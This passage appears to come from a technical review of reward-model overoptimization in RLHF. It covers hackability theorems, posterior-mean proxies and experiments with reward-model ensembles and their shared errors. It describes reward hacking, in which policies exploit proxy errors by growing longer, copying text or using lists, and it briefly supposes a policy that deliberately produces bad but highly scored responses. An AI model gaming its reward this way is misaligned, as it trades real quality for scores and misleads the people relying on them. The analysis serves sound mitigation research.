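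Their theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an *open set*, which roughly means they include every policy that a small enough change to some policy's probabilities can produce. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does, it gives every policy the same average score, or true quality is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so it is linear in those frequencies. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

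This standard is very demanding. Suppose three possible responses have true qualities of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy scores of 0, 1.2 and 2. The proxy ranks them correctly, so best-of-n sampling with it can never reduce true quality. But the proxy is still hackable. A policy that writes the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 1.1 on both measures. A policy that always writes the middle response averages 1.2 on the proxy and 1.0 in true quality, so switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score while lowering true quality.

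The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist besides those that rank every policy correctly. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of them is unhackable even though it ignores the third, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning just the other two rooms.

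A language model can represent infinitely many policies, since its weights vary continuously. But these policies do not contain an open set, because even billions of weights are far too few to adjust the probability of every possible next word in every possible text independently. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets that contain no open set, only one of which allows unhackable proxies. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a particular network allows them.

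The theorem also shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training will make it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", but also conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which is more than the theorem shows.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to proxies that correlate with true quality under a reference policy, such as the starting policy. Such a proxy counts as hackable only if the policy with the highest proxy score has lower true quality than the reference policy. A proxy with independent normal error is not hackable by this definition. Neither, in the limit, is one with independent heavy-tailed error, because true quality returns to its starting average without going below it. The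 definition therefore misses a proxy that loses all of its gains after the peak. The stricter definition counts some proxies as hackable even though they never cause a decline under best-of-n, so neither definition can replace measuring true quality as optimization increases.

### The posterior mean as a proxy

One kind of imperfect proxy causes no decline on average, however strongly it is optimized. The idea comes from decision analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines the disappointment that follows when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. In its illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Smith and Winkler's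 remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods before choosing.

For a reward model, the adjusted score is the *posterior mean*: the average true quality of a response, given the labels, over everything that those labels leave uncertain. Let T be the labels, q(y) the unknown true quality of the response y, and r(y) = E[q(y) | T] the proxy. If a policy chooses y with a probability π(y | T) that depends only on the labels, then

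E[q(chosen response) | T] = Σ π(y | T) · E[q(y) | T] = Σ π(y | T) · r(y).

The last sum is the expected proxy score. Aouad and colleagues use this equality in one of their proofs. It holds for every such policy, including the one that optimizes the proxy hardest, so the expected overstatement is zero at any optimization pressure. A larger KL budget cannot lower the highest attainable proxy score, because every policy within the smaller budget is still available. Expected true quality therefore cannot fall as the budget grows, though it may level off once the labels contain no further information.

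With independent normal error of the same size for every response, the posterior mean is the raw score times the slope, 0.5 or 0.8. Using the posterior mean instead of the raw score removes the overstatement but does not change which responses best-of-n selects. The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true quality has a mean of zero and a variance of one. If one response has a raw score of 3 with an error variance of 1, and another has a raw score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, their posterior means are 1.5 (3 × 0.5) and 1.6 (2 × 0.8), so the response with the lower raw score is the better choice.

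A correct adjustment also handles the more dangerous errors. With heavy-tailed error, a response with an extremely high raw score has a posterior mean close to that of an average response. In the example where the proxy is unreliable for poor responses, a raw score above 5 almost certainly comes from a poor response, so its posterior mean is negative and optimization would favor a more moderate raw score.

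All of this depends on the *prior*, the probabilities one assigns before seeing the labels. The prior has to describe how true quality varies among all the responses optimization might produce, including those unlike anything the labellers saw. It also has to describe how labels go wrong. For example, it must assign the right probability to labellers overlooking a feature, because the labels alone may not reveal the omission.

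If the prior is wrong, the adjusted score can overstate quality again. Suppose a developer assumes an error variance of 0.25 when it is really 1. The adjustment then multiplies raw scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the best of 1,000 responses, with a raw score of 4.6, has an adjusted score of 3.7 but a true quality of 2.3. True quality still rises in this case because the ranking is unchanged. If the prior is wrong about which kinds of response deserve less trust, the ranking will also be wrong, and true quality can fall.

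Part of the prior can come from data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the typical value and spread of the options from the whole collection instead of fixing them in advance. It works less well for the rare responses that strong optimization favours, because there are few comparable cases to estimate from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar distinction, calling the regressional effect the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!") and comparing the extremal effect to extrapolating beyond the data.

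Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. When they examined the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, all four distributions had a longer tail of low scores, so the assumed prior was only approximately right even in a gold-model experiment. Ordinary reward-model training does not compute a posterior mean in any case, because it produces one set of scores without averaging over the others that would explain the labels nearly as well.

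The equality also requires that the policy have no information about true quality beyond what the proxy takes into account. A policy would violate this condition if it could recognize which highly scored responses were bad and deliberately produced them. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial effect, and even a correct posterior mean would offer no guarantee against it. The guarantee also holds only on average over the uncertainty that remains after labeling, so a particular reward model may still overrate the responses it selects.

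### Predictions that separate the views

Because no finite search can rule out a later peak, a rising curve cannot refute the structural view. It is more useful to ask what kind of error causes the measured declines, because noise and missing features lead to different predictions:

- *Whether a peak persists at higher pressure.* If a repair only delays the decline, true quality should fall again under stronger optimization, and R/d should slope downward well before then. If the repair removes the cause, true quality should keep rising or level off.
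- *Whether different proxies fail on the same responses.* Suppose that two proxies have independent errors and a slope of 0.5. The best of 1,000 responses by one proxy has an average score of 4.6 on that proxy but only 2.3, its true quality, on the other. If both proxies have the same errors, it scores 4.6 on both. Missing features predict the second pattern whenever the proxies miss the same features.
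- *Whether removing noise leaves feature-based failures in place.* If random label mistakes cause the decline, cleaner labels should remove it. If the proxy relies on length or omits some aspect of quality, cleaner labels should make the early gains steeper, but optimization should still end in overlong or one-sided answers.

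## Combining several reward models: the rules and the experiments where the decline disappeared

Reward models trained on the same labels still make some different mistakes. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several such models, its *members*, into one. If one member's error gives a response too high a score, the other members can lower the response's combined score. An ensemble can therefore help only with errors that its members do not share, so experiments with ensembles also test how much of the measured decline comes from such errors.

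### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If k members give the response y to the prompt x the scores r₁(x, y), ..., r_k(x, y), the combined score is one of the following:

- *Mean*: r_mean(x, y) = (1/k) Σ r_i(x, y)
- *Worst case*: r_min(x, y) = min r_i(x, y), the lowest score that any member gives
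- *Uncertainty-weighted*: r_λ(x, y) = r_mean(x, y) − λ · (1/k) Σ [r_i(x, y) − r_mean(x, y)]²

The sum in the third rule, divided by k, is the variance of the members' scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules are *conservative*: they lower a response's score when members disagree about it.

Suppose five members score two responses, A and B:

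| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Four of the five members rank A above B, but the mean still picks B because of the single score of 6.0. The minimum and the weighted rule pick A. With λ below 0.12, the weighted rule would pick B too.

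The right choice depends on why the fifth member's score differs from the others. If that score is wrong, B's true score is probably about 1.5 and A is better. If B has a real merit that the other four scores don't reflect, the conservative rules reject the better response.

Conservative rules also need the members' scores to have the same zero. Bradley-Terry training leaves each member's zero arbitrary, so subtracting 6 from all of the fifth member's scores would change neither its predictions nor which response has the higher mean. But the fifth member would then score A at −4.0 and B at 0.0, the lowest score for each response, so the minimum and the weighted rule would both switch to B.

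How much each rule helps depends on the distribution of the reward models' errors. If the errors are independent and normal and have the same variance as true quality, the slope of true quality against the score is 0.5 for a single model. Averaging five models cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises the slope to 1/1.2 = 0.83. Taking the minimum of the five cuts the error variance only to 0.45 of a single model's, so it gives a noisier estimate than the average.

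The minimum handles rare, large errors better than the mean does. Suppose each member has the heavy-tailed error from the previous section, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The chance that one member overrates a response by more than 10 points is one in a thousand. For the mean of five to be off by that much, one member usually has to be off by about 50, and the chance of that is about one in 25,000. The minimum is off by more than 10 only if all five members are, which has a chance of one in 10¹⁵. The minimum's errors are still heavy-tailed by the strict definition, so in theory true quality would eventually return to its starting average, but no practical search would get that far. This calculation depends entirely on the members' errors being independent, since neither a mean nor a minimum can cancel an error that all members share.

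Coste and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that worst-case optimization will not lead to overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. If every response has at least one member that does not overrate it, the lowest score never exceeds true quality. Raising the lowest score therefore raises a lower bound on true quality, but true quality can still fall towards that bound. For example, worst-case optimization prefers a response with a true quality of 1.5 and a lowest score of 1.2 to one with a true quality of 3 and a lowest score of 1.0.

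### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a gold-model experiment with open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family of language models. The proxies were Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback on how well models follow instructions.

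The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which was better. The researchers then made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among human labellers. This noise is fairly harsh, since two labellers who each independently mislabel 25% of pairs agree on 62.5% of them, compared with the 72% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

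An ensemble normally had five members, all trained on the same complete data set. They differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Trained members matched 60% to 75% of the validation labels. As a baseline, the researchers optimized against each member separately and averaged the results.

The 44-million-parameter models trained without label noise had the same architecture, data and labels, but they behaved differently under optimization. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did, so validation loss was a poor predictor of which model would overoptimize. The different outcomes must come from the random seed, and an ensemble can average out that kind of error.

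### Best-of-n results

The researchers ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. With label noise, the average gold score of the single 44-million-parameter models rose and then fell. Using the mean of five models led to a higher gold score, but that score also declined. Under the worst-case rule and the weighted rule with λ = 0.5, the gold score had not declined by the end of the search.

Without label noise, none of the three rules led to a decline. But this is weaker evidence, because Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe within their best-of-n range unless they added noise.

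At n = 12,500, the end of the search, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% higher than the single models' average without noise and about 75% higher with noise. The abstract of Coste and colleagues gives the improvement as "up to 70%". With noise, the single models had already passed their peak, so the 75% includes both the decline that the ensembles avoided and any increase in the peak score. The percentages also depend on where the gold score's zero is set.

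Win rates avoid that problem. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter members, the ensemble's chosen response had a higher gold score than a single model's on about 58% of prompts, whether the ensemble used the mean (57.8%), the minimum (58.3%) or the weighted rule (58.2%). Most of the advantage therefore came from having five models, and the choice of rule added little at this optimization pressure. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the win rate rose to 72% for the mean and 74% for the weighted rule.

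### PPO results

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules gave higher gold scores than the mean or a single model, and the decline was smaller but did not disappear. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed the decline within the 3,000-step run, with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong (0.2) to avoid a decline, and its final gold score was considerably lower as a result.

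The mean needed a larger penalty than the conservative rules. Coste and colleagues chose the penalty that gave each method its best final gold score with noisy labels, which was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the other methods, including single models. A developer who has only human labels could not tune the penalty this way, because they would not have the gold score.

The choice of rule also affected win rates more under PPO than under best-of-n. With noisy labels and the smallest members, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single model on 51% of prompts, no clear improvement, while the weighted rule reached 59%. With the largest members, the figures were 56% and 63%. The standard deviations were 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 for best-of-n. The rule may matter more under PPO because PPO can learn to write more and more of whatever one member overrates,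 whereas best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting policy writes.

The members' disagreement during training supports this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose to about two and a half times its initial value when PPO optimized the mean, but rose by only about 20% under the weighted rule with λ = 0.1. Without noise, the variance started much lower but still almost tripled under the mean. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed. The scores can still be wrong when variance is low, since the members could all overrate the same response.

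In one example, the ensembles removed repetition but not invented facts. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated with small variations that the airport was "a major hub for a variety of airlines" until it ran out of space. The policies trained with the conservative rules avoided this repetition and correctly named Seattle-Tacoma International Airport, but one placed it 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. The airport is less than 20 miles south of the city centre.

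### Ensemble size, noise level and scale

Coste and colleagues found that increasing the ensemble from three members to four noticeably improved results, but adding a fifth usually helped little. Returns would diminish even if the members' errors were fully independent. In the normal example above, the slope is 0.75 with three members, 0.80 with four, 0.83 with five and 0.91 with ten. The small gain from a fifth member is therefore weak evidence that the members share their remaining errors. For the weighted rule, most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well.

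The main findings held when the researchers reversed 35% of the labels instead of 25%. They also varied the amount of training data for the 44-million-parameter models. More data raised the gold score with or without an ensemble, as Gao and colleagues had found, and ensembles raised it further at each data size. Larger proxies also raised the gold score, and ensembles again improved on them. The conservative rules helped even with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were nearly as large as the policy. PPO optimized the policy more slowly against these models, and the advantage over a single model became clearer when the run was doubled to 6,000 steps.

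These results show that ensembles are a useful addition to scaling. If no larger pretrained model is available, an ensemble also costs less than a larger reward model, because a developer only has to fine-tune the same pretrained model several times.

### What "eliminates" can mean at 8.4 nats

Coste and colleagues say that conservative ensembles "practically eliminate" overoptimization under best-of-n, which is a fair description of the measured range. But by the algebra of a truncated search, a curve still rising at 8.4 nats shows only that β is less than about 0.17α. The noisy single models peaked earlier, so their β was above that limit. The ensemble brought β below it, but the experiment does not show that β reached zero.

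A small decline near the end of the search would also be hard to see. The researchers calculated the average gold score at smaller n by reusing the same samples in many combinations, but at n = 12,500 each of the 1,000 prompts contributes only one selected response. If the gold scores of these responses have a standard deviation of one, the standard error of their average is about 0.03. Searching further would take a lot of computation, since this search took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

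The PPO runs are better evidence about stronger optimization. Without a KL penalty, policies trained against the same kind of conservative ensemble did decline, which shows that the conservative score still has errors that enough optimization can exploit. KL values for PPO and best-of-n are not comparable, so we cannot infer from these runs whether best-of-n would eventually fail, or at what n.

Coste and colleagues also ran PPO for 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a KL penalty of 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores remained stable, and the researchers suggest that performance would stay close to optimal "no matter how far the model is optimized". But a longer run does not necessarily optimize the policy further, because the policy may already have moved as far from its starting point as the KL penalty allows. The runs without a penalty are the better test, and the gold score declined in those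 runs.

The PPO results therefore suggest that the ensemble delays the decline rather than preventing it. The policy can go further before true quality falls, and a small KL penalty is then enough to stop it before that point. This is still a substantial practical gain, because the single reward model needed a penalty so strong that the policy lost much of the available improvement.

(The PPO distances in this experiment are not comparable with those in other papers either. Coste and colleagues estimated KL as the average of half the squared log ratio, which is close to the true value for small changes but can be far too high for large ones. If the log ratio were 20 for every response, the KL divergence would be 20 nats and the estimate 200.)

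### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models need five times the memory and computation of one, and PPO also has to run the policy and its reference copy. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get several reward estimates from little more than one model.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a shared network with three output layers, or heads, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and proxy had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. PPO against a single reward model reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score. The three-headed model gave a higher gold score, similar to that of three complete reward models. It needed only one pass through the training data, while each complete model needed three.

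The drawback is that all the heads depend on the same features, which the shared network extracts from the text. If these features don't capture whether a statement is true, for instance, no head can take it into account. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on summarization found only a weak relationship between actual error and disagreement among heads on a shared network, but they suggest that more open-ended instructions may produce more useful disagreement. They used three heads partly because they thought Coste and colleagues had found no benefit from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gain from the fourth.

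**Low-rank adapters.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, so ensemble members can share one network and each needs only its own adapter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, 2024) compared this design with shared-backbone heads and with complete reward models, using three members based on Llama-7B. GPT-4 judged the responses against those of a GPT-3 baseline. In best-of-n, adapters and complete models did best, and both beat a single reward model. In PPO, the complete models did not fit in memory, and adapters did best. Adapters worked poorly on their own, so the researchers first trained the whole network on part of the preference data.

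Zhang and colleagues found that the mean reward minus a multiple of the members' standard deviation worked no better than the mean alone. This seems to conflict with the result of Coste and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-n only at n = 50, 100 and 200, which reaches at most 4.3 nats. With so little optimization, there may have been little decline for a conservative rule to prevent.

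Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found a clear difference. They noticed that ordinary adapters tend to be too similar, so they added a term to the training loss that encourages them to differ. The term stacks the adapters' matrices and encourages a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, which is larger when the rows point in different directions.

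In the summarization experiment, the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, the proxy 350 million and the gold model 6 billion. When PPO optimized the mean of five diverse members, the gold score still declined significantly. When the researchers subtracted a multiple of the members' standard deviation from that mean, the gold score, averaged over four seeds, no longer declined during the run. With this penalty, the proxy score was lower and the gold score higher than without it. Zhai and colleagues caution that the penalty may be too conservative about good but unusual responses.

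Diversity made the disagreement between reward models more useful for detecting overoptimized responses. With ordinary adapters, disagreement increased quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from the overoptimized ones that appeared between 50 and 100. With diverse adapters, it increased more gradually over the whole range. Diversity did not change accuracy on the summarization labels, which was 69.7% with both kinds of adapter and 69.4% for a single fully trained model.

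**Averaged weights.** In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights instead of their scores. The result is a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any other. The method works because fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model have weights that remain close enough to average, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. In their tests, a model with weights interpolated between those of two reward models was at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

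If the members' weights differ only slightly, the averaged model's score is close to the average of their scores. WARM therefore approximates the mean rule with less compute. It does not produce separate scores for the members, so it can't support a conservative rule based on their minimum or variance.

On a summarization task, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to an automatic judge that stood in for human preferences. During training, a control reward that was not being optimized rose and then fell. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the control reward and kept it high for longer, an effect Ramé and colleagues describe as "delaying the collapse".

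They also argue that averaging weights handles wrong labels better than averaging scores. Each model memorizes wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the weights tends to erase the memorized labels and keep what the models have in common. They report that averaging the scores preserves the memorized mistakes on the training examples. On new responses, Coste and colleagues found that averaging scores helped more when the labels were noisy, though it did not stop the decline.

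**Merged experts.** In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside a single model. They copy some of its layers to make eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. They train the experts on preference labels, then merge them into one ordinary reward model by a weighted average. Training took about twice as long as for a single reward model, but scoring took the same time. An ensemble of four complete models took four times as long for both.

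With reward models based on TinyLlama-1.1B, the gold score under a single model rose early in PPO and then collapsed. Under the merged model, it peaked higher and then declined, but was still well above the single model's at the end of the 3,000 steps. With six active experts, the merged version reached a higher peak than the unmerged one but then declined, while the unmerged version's gold score generally kept rising. Merging saved computation but may have reduced the protection against overoptimization.

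### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have confirmed that ensembles help, but not that they eliminate the decline. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) repeated the comparison with reward models built for three larger language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B. To save computation, it used small reward models that took embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) as input. Averaging ten of them improved the results significantly, but the benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. Coste and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the difference between their 30% and 75% gains. Both results suggest that much of an ensemble's benefit comes from reducing the effect of random label noise, which cleaner labels would also do.

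Fu and Xue compared their merged model with four-member ensembles under all three rules, using a gold model with 13 billion parameters and the same KL penalty as Coste and colleagues, 0.01. They did not reproduce the advantage of the conservative rules, and the mean ensemble did best of the three against the merged model. When GPT-4.1 nano judged the final policies' responses, the six-expert merged model won 22% of comparisons with the mean ensemble and lost 18%, with ties in the rest. It won 28% and lost 12% against the worst-case ensemble, and won 24% and lost 14% against the weighted ensemble.

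The proxies and the gold model in that experiment learned from the same human labels, so the gold score is less independent of the proxies than in the earlier setup. The reward models were also weak. In separate tests on human judgments of helpfulness, a single TinyLlama reward model agreed with only 45% of the labels, which is worse than guessing, and the three ensembles agreed with about 55%. The rules may rank differently with better reward models.

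*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), a study in the same AlpacaFarm setting, provides the most direct evidence that combining reward models does not remove overoptimization completely. They trained a new reward model in each of four rounds of PPO and combined the models by taking the mean or minimum of their rewards or by averaging their weights. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every design they tried. Each round had 6,000 PPO steps, with a KL penalty of 0.0001, a hundredth of that in Coste and colleagues' main experiment, and most configurations were run with eight random seeds. The reward models differed in training data as well as seed, which should make their errors less alike than those of models that share every label. However, the models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at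 most 160 million in the proxy reward models.

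## Errors that all the reward models share

In most of these ensembles, every member started from the same pretrained language model, so the members may have inherited the same mistakes. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, raised this suspicion early. They fine-tuned copies of one language model on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, giving each copy a new output layer and a random half of the data. They replaced the human labels with labels drawn from the predictions of a model trained on the full data set, so that they would know the right answers.

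The ensemble members' disagreement about a pair of summaries poorly predicted their error on that pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variance. In a separate test with the human labels, choosing to label the pairs on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members had remained too similar to the model they were all copied from.

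### Members with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much the shared starting point matters by pretraining five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built some five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed, and others whose members shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

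The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with the source article. The reward models for Reddit summaries and dialogue learned from human preference labels, while those for news summaries learned to classify whether one text follows from another. The loss for the preference-trained ensemble members included an extra term that pulls the two scores in each labelled pair towards a sum of zero, to give these members a common zero point.

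Two evaluators provided estimates of true quality. One was T5-XXL, a reward model larger than the proxies and fine-tuned on the same data. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that compared pairs of responses and had not been trained on the preference labels.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on validation data. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often chose different responses. Given the same 64 summaries of a post, two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary for 43% of posts, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining.

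By its own score, a reward model's best-of-64 choice was 2.2 points better than a random draw. Models with the same pretraining scored the improvement at 2.0 points, and models with different pretraining scored it at 1.7. Models that share pretraining therefore share part of the overestimate, so comparing their scores reveals only some of it.

In best-of-n, ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single model. With the largest reward models and the mean rule, T5-XXL rated the selected Reddit summary above one from the starting policy 90.0% of the time for pretraining ensembles, 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for a single model. In dialogue, where n was 32 instead of 64, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the conservative rules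 did slightly better only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. These searches stop at 3.2 nats, so they are weak evidence about what happens under strong optimization.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. The researchers trained a separate policy for 20,000 PPO steps at each strength of the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty allowed more optimization. On the dialogue task, T5-XXL gave the final policies these average scores:

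| Reward models (mean rule for ensembles) | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M, single | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| 220M, five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| 220M, five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| 770M, single | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| 770M, five fine-tuning seeds | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| 770M, five pretraining seeds | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.29 |

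With 220-million-parameter members, using different pretraining seeds raised the peak score and moved it to a weaker penalty, but the score still fell when the penalty weakened further, so this only delayed overoptimization. With 770-million-parameter members, neither the ensemble with different pretraining seeds nor the one with different fine-tuning seeds declined in the tested range, although the single model did. On the Reddit task, however, when the penalty weakened from 0.03 to 0.01 at this size, the score fell from 1.66 to 1.56 with different fine-tuning seeds but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with different pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter members, the two ensembles ended with almost the same score on Reddit summaries, 2.36 and 2.37, so the advantage of separate pretraining was not uniform.

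These scores probably understate the problem, because T5-XXL was trained on the same labels as the proxies and may make some of the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 to judge policies trained with the largest reward models, they found more overoptimization, and win rates fell as KL divergence grew. They concluded that ensembles mitigate overoptimization but do not eliminate it, a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues had reached.

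### Failures that the members had in common

On the news task, ensembles improved little on single models, and it hardly mattered which seed the members differed in. A possible explanation is that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries. A short summary makes few claims, so it has few chances to contradict the article.

They identified five such changes in the policies' outputs:

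- *Lists*: In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from roughly 8% in the labelled data to about 50% under the ensemble and under three of its members.
- *Length*: Reddit summaries became much longer under every member and doubled in length under the ensemble.
- *Copying*: The longest stretch of text that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled under the ensemble.
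- *Brevity*: News summaries quickly became shorter under every member.
- *Missing numbers*: Fewer news summaries contained any numerical values, again under every member.

The labels only partly explain these errors. Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more, and optimization greatly exaggerated both preferences. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so counting them would not have shown that the reward models would favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these errors to extrapolation. Ensemble members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences between the models matter, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

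The researchers measured how often these features occurred, but not how much each one reduced quality. Some posts deserve a longer summary and some questions deserve a list, so these features are not always faults. Still, the outputs had moved far outside the range of the labelled data, and the ensemble did not prevent this. That fits the missing-features explanation, in which different proxies fail on the same responses.

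### What averaging cancels

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint, explain why more members help only up to a point. Let a member's error be its score for a response minus the response's true quality. Suppose that the errors average zero over the policy's responses, that each member's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the mean of J members then has the variance

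σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The formula follows from writing out the variance of a sum. The sum of J errors has J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², and taking the mean divides the total by J². The 1/J term vanishes as members are added, but the other term approaches ρσ². Dividing σ² by the variance of the mean gives the *effective number of members*,

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is the number of independent members that would reduce the error equally well. It can never exceed 1/ρ.

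The members' disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, has the expected value

σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

provided that the members agree on the zero for each prompt. This expression and the error variance of the mean add up to exactly σ². Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging has already cancelled. For five members with σ² = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean | Effective members |
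|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The ensemble that disagrees most has the most accurate mean, and the one that agrees almost perfectly is barely better than a single model.

A third response, C, added to the earlier example of responses A and B, shows what this means for the rules that combine scores. Suppose C has a true quality of 1.0 but all five members overrate it by about 2 points:

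| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.004 | 3.0 |

The mean, the minimum and the weighted rule all select C, and so would the median. A larger λ would not help, because the members' scores vary no more for C than for A.

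Ensembles also change which errors the policy exploits. With ρ = 0.5, half of a single model's error variance comes from errors that all the members share. Averaging five members reduces the total variance to 0.6 of a single model's, and the shared errors account for 0.5 of that 0.6, or 83%. If the errors are normally distributed, shared errors also account for 83% of the selected response's overstatement. The overstatement is smaller than with a single model, but most of what remains doesn't show up as disagreement among the members.

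### Why the members' scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no statistic computed from the scores alone can detect that C is overrated. Suppose we have any set of values for the true quality of the responses and for the members' errors, and a function h that assigns each response a number and averages zero over the policy's responses. If we add h to the true quality of each response and subtract it from every member's error, the two changes cancel, so every score stays the same. The errors also still average zero. But the true qualities and the shared errors are now different.

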